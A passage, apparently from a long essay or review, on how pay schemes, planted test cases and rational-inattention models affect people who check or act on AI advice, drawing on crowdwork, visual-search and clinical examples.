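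| Accuracy where people did better, dynamic | 9.7 | 1.4 |

There is strong evidence that the bonuses changed behavior. They changed which button people pressed, and people in the static arm submitted the AI's answer after choosing "solve" much more often than people in the baseline arm. The evidence does not establish an effect on accuracy. In the dynamic arm, the overall effect could be anywhere from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about five. The gain on images where people did better, from 49.9% to 57.3%, is more promising and matches the theory's prediction, but confirming it would take a larger study.

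The weights also distort the averages. Because p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0 or 1, someone who accepted one answer in twenty counts about five times as much as someone who accepted half, which pulls the acceptance figures for the bonus arms downwards. Each of the three groups contained ten images, so the average of their acceptance rates should roughly equal the overall rate. That average is about 33% in the dynamic arm, compared with the reported 19.9%, and 21% in the static arm, compared with 13.0%. The dynamic bonus probably reduced acceptance from about a half to about a third, which is still a large effect.

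### Right answers per session

The dynamic arm had the highest accuracy but, by a rough estimate, the fewest right answers per person, because people in it completed fewer images. Multiplying each arm's accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 16.3 right answers per person in the baseline arm, 17.0 in the static arm and 15.4 in the dynamic arm.

The dynamic scheme also produced the fewest wrong labels, about 8.2 compared with 9.1 in the baseline arm. So if unfinished images stay unlabelled, the dynamic scheme is better only when a wrong label does at least as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for a medical scan, but probably not for one of a million training images. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The number of images completed differed significantly between the dynamic and static arms, but the difference between the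 dynamic and baseline arms was only a weak trend.

People in the dynamic arm rated their mental load 0.40 points above the baseline average of 4.18, while the static arm's ratings were almost the same as the baseline's. This is another sign that "solving" in the static arm often involved little extra thought. Holstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the dynamic arm's drop in completed images to the higher load, but their interval for that share runs from below −100% to above 200%, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

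People in the dynamic arm seem to have worked harder for less money. People in the baseline arm earned about 98p for their right answers. A rough estimate for the dynamic arm, based on the accuracy and acceptance figures, is 80p, because the lower reward on every image outweighed the bonuses. Holstein and colleagues themselves recommend compensating workers for the added mental demands and giving them a say in how such schemes work.

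### When a bonus buys better work

Researchers studying paid online work faced a similar question before AI advice was common. Some studies had found that bonuses improved quality, and others had found no effect. To find out why the results differed, Ho, Suri and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) ran experiments with four kinds of task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The base pay in their bonus schemes was $0.50.

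In the first experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had planted in an article. Some workers were offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that others found. They caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. A bonus also helped when workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, but it made no significant difference when they copied out handwriting or transcribed heavily accented speech.

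The handwriting task left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. But they got only 75.4% right in the speech task, and bonuses still didn't help. Ho and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people do it better when they try harder. Workers who spent longer on the proofreading and picture tasks tended to do better, while time and quality were not significantly related in the other two. This is a correlation across four tasks, and more capable workers may also be more patient, but the explanation is plausible, since someone who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may not do much better by replaying it.

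A bonus can make people solve cases better only if P_H rises with effort. The bonus rule treats P_H as fixed for anyone who solves a case, so a designer can't use it to predict whether a bonus will make people solve cases better or only more often. Extra effort may help less with distorted photographs than with proofreading, as it does with accented speech, because looking at a blurred shape for longer doesn't always reveal what it is. If so, even a bonus that nobody could collect by copying the AI would improve accuracy only by moving people away from its answer on images they are more likely than the AI to get right.

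Ho and colleagues suggest that before introducing a bonus, a platform could give a small group of workers the task at fixed pay and plot their time against the quality of their work. If the slower workers do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help. For tasks with AI advice, the platform would have to hide the advice during this test, since otherwise the fastest workers might do well by accepting all of it.

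The bonus size and the target also matter. In the proofreading task, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, and the gains flattened out once the bonus was large. Targets of 25% and 75% of the mistakes worked about equally well, but a target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Another of their findings matters for any experiment with a "no bonus" group. Ho and colleagues told some workers that they would receive their base pay if they found just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The workers without a guarantee had apparently been trying harder because they feared that poor work would be rejected, which would lose them both the payment and some of their reputation on the site. Prolific participants may have similar fears. If so, a right answer in Holstein and colleagues'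 baseline arm was worth more than 6p, and people there had a stronger reason to think than the model implies.

### Paying for accuracy when an AI gives advice

Pay can improve results by getting people to try harder. When people have an AI's advice, pay can also get them to choose better between their own answer and the AI's. Two further experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues separate these effects fairly well. Both used the same film questions, unreliable AI and $0.10 stakes as before, but the researchers reminded people of the stakes at every question.

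Without the AI, money made no difference. People got 28% of the answers right without stakes and 27% with them in one experiment, and 27% either way in the other. This is what one would expect of a task that doesn't respond to effort, since payment can't make someone remember the color of a cartoon turtle. With the AI, however, the stakes raised accuracy from 11% to 16% in the experiment where people could ask for advice and from 7% to 14% in the one where it appeared automatically. Money seems to have made people more willing to trust what they remembered. (In the earlier experiment with the same payments, stakes had also helped people without the AI, so the contrast isn't perfectly consistent.)

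In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people given incentives and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles they faced without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% for people given neither. They were also better at rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers, perhaps partly because they could work out the right ones more often.

Paying people for accuracy can increase their reliance on advice rather than reduce it. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed pay with pay for individual performance and with tournaments, in which people compete for a prize, in a price estimation task with almost 1,500 participants. Both kinds of performance pay led people to spend more time on the task and rely more on the algorithm.

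The threshold rule predicts less reliance when the stakes are higher, but only on the assumption that following advice takes less effort than deciding alone. People who are reluctant to use an algorithm at first may follow it more when they care about the result, and using a numerical estimate well can take some thought. Greiner and colleagues also found that people used the advice more when they heard that the algorithm incorporated human expertise, especially if they were on fixed pay. This suggests that some people had ignored the advice for reasons unrelated to effort.

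An important argument against the bonus θ for deciding alone is that it only pushes people away from the AI. In a task where people already use advice too little, it would make that problem worse. Pay for accuracy can move people towards the AI or away from it, depending on whether they believe the AI or their own judgment is more accurate.

Paying people for accuracy may also have no effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people who check AI output, reports that a bonus made no statistically significant difference to raters' accuracy. Without assistance, raters were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one. With an AI that supplied search results and evidence, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%. The researchers ran the assisted sessions with a bonus a week after the others, so differences between the groups could have hidden a small effect, but a large one seems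 unlikely.

### Bonuses that copying cannot earn

A designer who still wants to reward independent work has to pay for a result that people can't get by copying the AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, suggests a bonus for being right when the AI is wrong, which someone who copies the AI's answer can't earn.

The guide also suggests rewarding a right final answer that follows an initial disagreement with the AI. This works only if people give their first answer honestly. With 16 categories, a random first answer would nearly always differ from the AI's. A participant could enter one, switch to the AI's answer, and collect the bonus whenever the AI was right, again without looking at the image.

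Another possibility is to pay for checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a payment that rises with how thoroughly a worker checks the AI's output. In its worked example, the payment leads more types of worker to check the output instead of passing it on, and fewer produce worse work because of the AI. The change comes mainly from workers who are moderately good at checking but had little reason to do it. However, the employer has to be able to observe how thoroughly they check. A platform can record how long a reviewer keeps a post open or whether she looks up the rule, but she can leave a page open without reading it.

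A platform doesn't need to watch people work to reward them for being right when the AI is wrong. But it must find out which of the AI's labels were wrong, and if the AI is right on 97 of every 100 posts, a reviewer would have only three chances per 100 posts to earn the reward.

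## Paying for checking when the AI is rarely wrong

Ordinary pay for right answers also gives a reviewer less reason to check as the AI improves. When the AI's error rate falls from one post in ten to one in a hundred, checking each post carefully takes the same effort but raises her pay only a tenth as often.

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that getting people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets more reliable. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, lists three ways a rational firm might respond, even when people and AI together would do best. The firm might delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

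### Why the pay has to grow

Yin and colleagues model the problem as follows. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e). If the AI is wrong, she catches and corrects the error with probability q(e). If she finds no error, she submits the AI's label. Her label is then right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose she earns R for each right label. A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is how fast her chance of catching an error rises with effort. It also raises her cost at the rate c′(e). She does best where the two are equal:

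R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, with costs in pence. At full effort, she catches every error at a cost of half a penny per post. At an effort of one half, she catches half the errors at a cost of an eighth of a penny. The condition becomes R × p = e, so a platform that wants an effort of one half has to set R at 0.5/p pence.

| AI's error rate (p) | Reward per right label (R) | Right labels | Expected pay per post |
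|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 pence | 95% | 4.75 pence |
| 1% | 50 pence | 99.5% | 49.75 pence |
| 0.1% | 500 pence | 99.95% | 499.75 pence |

The reviewer's effort costs her the same eighth of a penny in every row. Almost all of the extra money is for labels the AI got right without her. At an error rate of 1%, those labels account for 49.5 of the 49.75 pence, and her corrections account for the other 0.25.

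Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment projects that need work from both people and AI. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's "rent", or pay beyond what compensates for the work. This money goes to the worker, so it doesn't reduce net value, but the designer may decide not to offer it. If a correct label is worth £1 to the platform and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an effort of one half prevents one error in 200 posts, worth half a penny per post. That is four times what the effort costs the reviewer, but no platform would pay nearly 50 pence for it.

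Checking also prevents fewer errors when the AI is more reliable, which makes the paradox less worrying when stakes are modest. At an error rate of 0.1%, an effort of one half is worth a twentieth of a penny per post but costs an eighth of a penny, so the platform should want less effort. The paradox matters most where a single error does great harm, because checking can then be worthwhile even when the AI almost never fails.

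### How general the result is

Yin and colleagues prove two versions of the result. If pay is linear in the number of correct labels and workers are risk-neutral (they care only about their average pay), sustaining a given level of effort requires expected pay of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort. This bound holds whether the platform rewards every correct label or only correct labels in a random sample that it audits.

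The other version covers any payment rule that depends only on which answers are right, including bonuses for reaching an accuracy target or agreeing with other reviewers. For risk-neutral workers, the pay must then grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This is a much weaker bound than 1/p, because when the error rate p falls from 10% to 1%, 1/p rises tenfold but log(1/p) only doubles. The required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

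The proof relies on the fact that effort can change accuracy very little when the AI is reliable. Going from no effort to full effort raises the share of right labels only from 1 − p to 1, so expected pay has to rise steeply over that narrow range. If x is the share of right labels, the slope of expected pay has to be at least proportional to 1/(1 − x), which means expected pay grows without limit as x approaches 1.

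This argument assumes that pay cannot be negative. If the platform could instead fine the reviewer 50 pence for each wrong label, and the AI were wrong 1% of the time, she would again choose an effort of one half and would pay an average of a quarter of a penny per post in fines. A fixed fee of three eighths of a penny would cover both the fines and her effort, so the platform's net cost would be an eighth of a penny. Few workers would accept such terms, as with the fines considered earlier.

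The proof also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that nonlinear rewards can't avoid the growing cost is too strong if the platform knows the error rate, p, and can choose a rule to suit it. For example, the platform could pay only for perfect batches and make each batch 1/p posts long. At an error rate of 10%, it would pay about 8 pence for a perfect batch of ten. At 1%, it would pay about 82 pence for a perfect batch of 100. In both cases, the reviewer's best choice is an effort of one half, and her pay averages just under half a penny per post.

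Batch bonuses have practical drawbacks, though. The platform has to find out whether all 100 labels were right, and winning depends heavily on luck. With the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who never looks at a post would still win the bonus 37% of the time, compared with 61% for one who makes an effort of one half.

### Paying only for corrected errors

The impossibility result also leaves out bonuses for being right when the AI is wrong. Suppose such a prize is the only pay on offer. To get an effort of one half, the prize has to be 0.5/p, the same as the reward in the table. But the reviewer now wins it on only p × 0.5 of the posts, so her expected pay is

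(0.5/p) × p × 0.5 = 0.25 pence

This is the same at every error rate. The platform gets the same effort as before without paying for the AI's own right answers.

However, the prizes become large and rare. At an error rate of 1%, each prize is 50 pence and the reviewer wins one about every 200 posts. If the platform audits only one post in ten, the prize has to rise to £5. A reviewer who labels 1,000 posts would then earn £2.50 in prizes on average, but would have about a 61% chance of winning no prizes. Many people would want extra pay to accept that risk.

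In yes-or-no tasks, such as choosing "keep" or "remove", a reviewer could also reverse every AI label without reading anything. She would correct all of the AI's errors and earn half a penny per post, compared with an eighth of a penny for honest work after subtracting her effort. She would also ruin 99 of every 100 labels. The platform can prevent this by paying a fixed fee and deducting half a penny from it for each correct label she reverses, which leaves almost no gain from reversing everything. The problem is smaller in tasks with many categories, because she has to name the right one.

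Scoring rules extend the same idea to people who report probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the AI's forecast is a and the reviewer's is h, a platform can pay her in proportion to her improvement on the AI:

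(a − y)² − (h − y)²

Copying the AI means that h = a, so it always earns zero. Now suppose she has learned more about the case than the AI and the true probability, given what she knows, is h. If she reports it, her average pay is

h(1 − a)² + (1 − h)a² − h(1 − h) = (h − a)²

For example, the AI might give a 90% chance that a post breaks the rules. If the reviewer reads the thread and correctly lowers this to 40%, she earns 0.25 units on average. If she lowers it only to 88%, she earns 0.0004. Her payment depends on how much her checking changes the forecast. Reporting anything other than her true belief lowers her average pay. If she knows nothing beyond the AI's calibrated forecast of 90% and flips it to 10%, she loses 0.64 units on average.

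The rule still has a problem when the AI is nearly certain. If a calibrated AI gives 99%, finding out the truth earns a reviewer only 0.0099 units on average, so each unit has to be worth about 50 pence to produce an effort of one half (assuming this effort gives her an even chance of learning the truth). A reviewer who is confidently wrong could then lose about 50 pence on one post. If the platform adds a fee to every post so that she can never lose money on one, the fee is about 50 pence, and the original cost returns. The platform could avoid most of this cost by subtracting her losses from her gains over a month.

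### Hidden test cases

Yin and colleagues propose using hidden test cases to make errors more common, instead of making the prizes larger. Each post is a test with probability ρ, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting the wrong label on it. She can't tell which posts are tests before she checks them, so she has the same reason to make an effort on all of them. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the condition is

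ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The condition no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the worked example, it becomes e = ρ × b. If 5% of posts are tests (ρ = 0.05) and she earns 10 pence for each test she corrects (b = 10), she chooses an effort of one half. Her expected pay per post is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 pence.

That costs the same on average as paying for corrected errors, but the risk is lower. She earns 10 pence about once every 40 posts instead of 50 pence once every 200, and the platform doesn't have to investigate real posts to decide whether to pay her. Her opinion of the AI also matters less, which helps because, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) emphasises, workers may misjudge what an AI can do. If pay depends on accuracy, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes half as many errors as it does will choose half the intended effort. With hidden tests, she only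 needs to know ρ and b.

The quarter of a penny leaves out the cost of preparing the tests and the time the reviewer spends on them, which produces no new labels. Yin and colleagues work out how many tests to use when the platform wants the most precise statistical estimate for its budget. If base pay is 1 penny per post, the bonus is 10 pence and preparing tests costs almost nothing, their formula puts the share of tests at about 9%.

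The bonus also has the flipping problem, because in a yes-or-no task a reviewer who reverses every label passes every test and earns half a penny per post without thinking. Yin and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that a reviewer who finds no error submits the AI's label. A real platform would also need to include some posts on which the AI's label is known to be right, and deduct pay when a reviewer changes it.

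#### Making tests that people can't recognise

A platform can plant errors by altering the AI's output, for example by changing a label or moving the box the AI drew around an object. This is easy to do at scale, but the planted errors should look like ones the AI would really make. A platform can also reuse posts where people corrected the AI's real errors. These errors look natural, but the supply is limited, so Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds. A platform that doesn't control the AI can add cases the AI is known to get wrong, though this may give reviewers an unusual mix of cases.

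If reviewers can partly recognise the tests, their effort on an ordinary post depends on how likely they think it is to be a test. In the example, a reviewer who thinks the chance is 4% instead of 5% lowers her effort on ordinary posts from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can spot every test before making any effort, she has no reason to check the other posts.

Whether workers can recognise a planted error as a test matters less when the hard part is finding the error. A proofreader might find a planted spelling mistake easier to correct than a real one, but she still has to read the text to find it. Planting errors in numerical answers is harder, because a careful worker may reasonably let an error stand if it is too small, and anyone can see it if it is too large.

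#### Showing people false advice

The scheme deliberately shows reviewers wrong advice, but the platform doesn't have to keep this secret. In the model, reviewers know the share of tests and the bonus, so the platform can announce both without revealing which posts are tests.

Tests can cause problems even when they are announced. If 5% of posts are tests and the AI is wrong on 1% of the others, about five in six of the wrong labels that a reviewer sees are planted. She might conclude that the AI is much worse than it is and start rejecting good advice. Any probability displayed beside a planted label is also misleading, so even a calibrated AI will appear overconfident. Telling her after each test that the error was planted would help, and a platform could do this without revealing which post is the next test.

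#### What the simulations tested

Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, with no human participants. The simulated workers responded to pay as the model predicts. One simulation used a survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of the candidates' messages. Another used protein data to estimate how strongly a chemical modification was associated with an irregular structure.

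The method needed about 80% less money than three alternatives to reach the same precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data. Of the alternatives, the classical method used only human labels, the uniform method combined AI predictions with human labels for randomly chosen cases, and the active method chose cases for human labelling according to how uncertain the AI was. All three paid workers enough to produce an effort of 0.8. None paid only for corrected errors, so the savings don't show that hidden tests cost less than paying that way.

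In further simulations on the survey data, the method still beat the alternatives when workers put the chance of a test at 80% of its true value, and when they made only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the model predicted. But these simulated workers responded to the bonus as the model predicts, only more weakly. None of them learned to recognise tests, flipped answers or lost trust in the AI.

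### What happens when people look for rare things

Research on visual search offers evidence from real people, although they usually looked for objects in images without an AI's advice. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a classic 2005 result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1% of the images.

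The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with even rarer targets, in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work.

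This fits the prediction that people check less when checking seldom finds anything, but reduced effort is only part of the explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but they could tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. The shift in how much evidence people needed was large, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

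Needing more evidence before reporting a rare target can be sensible. If only one bag in 100 contains a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless, so someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible should usually let the bag through. This becomes a problem when missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, and pay can help in that case. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding correct answers and penalising misses reduced the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, although a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

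Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every image whether they had been right. This feedback could help a reviewer learn when to trust the AI, but she may also learn from it that checking rarely finds an error.

### Whether planted cases help

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 images. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and told the students where it was after each one. The students then found more of the Ts in the other images, with no clear increase in false alarms.

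In their second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students while 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% of the other. Planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in images without a target, the students looked at about 17 of the 24 items whether or not the session included planted targets. They looked first at items that resembled the more common planted target.

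Yin and colleagues' model assumes that a given amount of effort helps reviewers catch all kinds of error equally well, and these results suggest that this is too simple. If a platform plants only wrong labels about slang, its reviewers may get better at catching slang errors but keep missing the AI's mistakes about satire. Planted errors therefore need to cover the kinds of error the AI makes, including any the platform may not know about yet.

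Becker and colleagues' participants earned course credit and got no bonus for finding planted targets, so the benefit didn't come from the financial incentive in the model. A follow-up experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common.

The evidence is less encouraging when the alternative is a second reader. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two protocols that required the same amount of work. In one, two people examined each image. In the other, one person examined each image, plus extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%, and the researchers told participants about them.

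In the first experiment, people with the extra images took longer to decide that an image had no target (22.8 seconds compared with 13.5). They found more targets, but they probably also raised more false alarms. In a second experiment with more realistic images, people found more targets and raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from other shapes, but each had only 14 initial observers, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, a designer who plants cases should measure how many right answers people wrongly change as well as how many errors they catch.

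Lying to people about their performance has a similar drawback. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers in a mammogram task and that most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling images with cancer from those without.

Airports have tested working screeners with planted cases for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems that add a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tell the screener whether they caught it. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can resume work. Their incentive is therefore to avoid being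 taken off the job temporarily, rather than to earn a bonus.

Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of the fictional threats, but we can't tell from this how many real threats they would catch, because some of the fictional ones look fake. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images where the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those showing a bag. The raters knew that every threat was fictional and were looking for flaws, so screeners probably notice fewer of them during normal work. The raters said that only 14% of the images looked artificial in general.

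### AI that fails predictably

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, Bastani and Cachon advise preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People can then focus their checking on the cases where the AI is likely to fail.

The worked example shows how much this could save. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of posts overall, but all of its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of posts, such as those containing new slang. Its error rate on those posts is 20%, so a reward of 2.5 pence per right label is enough to produce an effort of one half. If the platform pays the reward only on those posts, it spends an average of about 0.11 pence across all posts instead of 49.75 pence, and the reviewer still catches half of the AI's errors. She makes no effort on the other 95% of posts, where the AI makes no errors.

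In practice, some errors will fall outside the recognisable group, and a reviewer who checks only that group will miss them. The platform would still have to audit a sample of the other posts to find out how many errors it is missing.

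## How advice changes what people go on to find out

After receiving an AI's advice, people can put effort into gathering more information as well as checking the answer. A doctor who sees an AI's risk score may order a scan, ask about other medicines or read old notes before choosing a treatment, and the score affects which of these seem worth doing. Automation bias can cut this search short, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

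The theory of rational inattention explains how even accurate advice can lead the doctor to search less and make worse decisions, even if she reasons perfectly. Stopping early is therefore not necessarily a mistake on her part.

### What it costs to find something out

Rational inattention models how people choose what to find out. A person starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility. She can then get signals, such as a test result or a closer reading of a thread, which shift that belief. She chooses the signals that maximise her expected payoff minus their cost, and then acts.

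The theory needs a price for every possible signal. It usually charges for the reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. If there are two possibilities and one of them has probability m, the entropy in bits is

−m × log₂ m − (1 − m) × log₂(1 − m)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80% chance has 0.72 bits, and certainty has none. A search that takes someone from 50% to 80% sure therefore provides 0.28 bits of information.

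Suppose a reviewer earns 10p for each correct label, each bit of information costs her 5p of effort, and she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a post breaks the rules.

| How sure she is when she stops | Information bought | Effort | Expected reward | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no search) | 0 bits | 0p | 5.0p | 5.0p |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.6p | 7.0p | 6.4p |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.4p | 8.0p | 6.6p |
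| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2.7p | 9.0p | 6.3p |
| 100% | 1 bit | 5.0p | 10.0p | 5.0p |

She does best to stop when she is 80% sure. Becoming certain would leave her no better off than guessing. In general, if R is the reward for a right label and w is the price of a bit, she stops at odds of 2^(R/w) to 1, which here is 4 to 1.

Her stopping point doesn't depend on where she starts. If an AI's label makes her 70% sure that the post breaks the rules, she still searches until she is 80% sure one way or the other. If the label makes her 90% sure, she has already passed her stopping point and doesn't read the post. In this example, advice can reduce her search but can't leave her less sure than she would have been without it.

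### A machine that raises accuracy and one kind of error

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) used this theory to study machine predictions. In its model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision and gains equally from a correct yes and a correct no. The machine gives her accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which she absorbs without effort. In the main version, a negative reading rules a case out, while a positive one only makes it more likely.

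Suppose 30% of posts break the rules. The AI clears half of all posts, always correctly, and flags the other half, of which 60% break the rules. Without the AI, the reviewer searches until she is 80% sure, so she is right 80% of the time. With the AI, she is right about all the cleared posts and 80% of the flagged ones, or 90% overall.

The formulas that Boyacı and colleagues derive also give the rate of each kind of error in this example.

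| Share of all posts | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless posts removed | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Rule-breaking posts kept | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Wrongful removals double because the reviewer starts out 60% sure that a flagged post breaks the rules, so she needs little more evidence to remove it. Her pay is the same whether she wrongly removes a post or misses a violation. But if a wrongful removal does more than four times as much harm, the platform is worse off with this AI, even though the reviewer's accuracy has risen.

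In this example, the reviewer's average effort falls from 0.8p to 0.6p per post, but advice can also increase effort. If she is short of time and each bit of information costs her 10p, she stops reading at odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Without the AI, she is already 70% sure that any given post is harmless, so she keeps every post without reading it. When the AI flags a post, she becomes unsure enough to read it, and her average effort rises from nothing to about 0.3p per post. Boyacı and colleagues find that machine input increases effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

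Advice that leaves the answer open can also encourage people to look for more information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photos. Seeing that the model is uncertain may prompt the doctor to gather more evidence.

### When accurate advice can lower decision quality

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask whether advice always improves decisions when people can choose what else to find out. In their model, a person receives accurate advice, updates her belief correctly, gathers whatever further information has the most value after subtracting its cost, and then acts. They study the quality of her decision, not counting the cost of her search.

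A graph can show when quality falls. It plots the decision quality she reaches after her best search against the belief she starts from. Advice moves her from one starting belief to one of several others, which average out to the original. In the example above, she moves to 60% half the time and to zero the other half, so the average is still 30%. Her average quality with advice is then the height, at 30%, of the straight line joining the graph's points at zero and 60%. Quality falls if this is lower than the graph itself at 30%, which is her quality without advice.

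A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the graph of decision quality is convex, accurate advice can't lower quality, whatever the person believes at the start. If it isn't convex, some AI with just two possible outputs will lower quality for some starting belief.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as "breaks the rules" and "harmless", the graph is convex for any payoffs, any finite number of available actions and a broad family of search costs. The reason is the same as in the reviewer's case. If the advice leaves a person between two stopping points, she searches until she reaches one of them. If it takes her past either one, she acts with more certainty than her own search would have given her.

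When there are three possibilities instead of two, people have more than one question to answer. Advice about one question can then remove their reason to do a search that would also have helped answer another.

### The doctor who stops testing

In Chen and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Low-risk patients (30%) gain 1 from treatment, patients with a contraindication (60%) lose 3, and severely ill patients (10%) gain 3. Leaving a patient untreated is worth zero. Each bit of information the doctor gathers reduces the payoff by about 0.69.

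Treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, so a doctor who couldn't run tests would treat nobody. With tests, she treats about 23% of patients. If an AI flags every severe patient and no one else, she treats the flagged patients and neither tests nor treats the rest. Of those unflagged patients, a third are low-risk and two thirds are contraindicated.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
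|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients treated | 44.5% | 0% |
| Contraindicated patients treated | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe patients treated | 85.6% | 100% |
| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Decision quality falls by 17.6%, while net value more than doubles. Severe patients gain because the doctor no longer misses any of them, and contraindicated patients gain because she no longer treats a few of them by mistake. Low-risk patients lose more than these two groups gain combined, because in every 1,000 patients, about 133 low-risk people no longer get a treatment that would have helped them.

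Without the AI, the doctor uses tests to find patients who can safely have the treatment. The large benefit to severe patients helps justify this testing, which also finds many low-risk patients. Once the AI has identified the severe patients, the tests can only find low-risk ones. Knowing for certain which of the remaining patients to treat would be worth a third of a unit per patient but would cost 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that a less thorough test isn't worthwhile either.

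The size of the loss depends on the price of testing. At half the original price, decision quality is 0.533 without the AI and 0.505 with it, so the loss shrinks to about 5%. At one and a half times the original price, the same AI raises quality from 0.196 to 0.300, because the doctor finds few low-risk patients without it. In these calculations, the AI lowers quality only when it replaces a search that was working fairly well.

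### Tests that come at a fixed price

Entropy pricing assumes that people can get exactly as much information as they like, in any form. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) objects that people who use AI typically choose among existing tools and can't freely redesign the signals. Much human search is limited in the same way, as when a doctor must either order a whole blood test or go without one.

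The loss in the treatment example doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose the only available test costs 0.4 and identifies the patient's type with certainty. Without the AI, the doctor tests everyone, which gives a quality of 0.6 and a net value of 0.2. With the AI, testing each remaining patient would be worth only a third of a unit, less than the test costs, so she stops testing. Quality halves to 0.3, while net value rises to 0.3.

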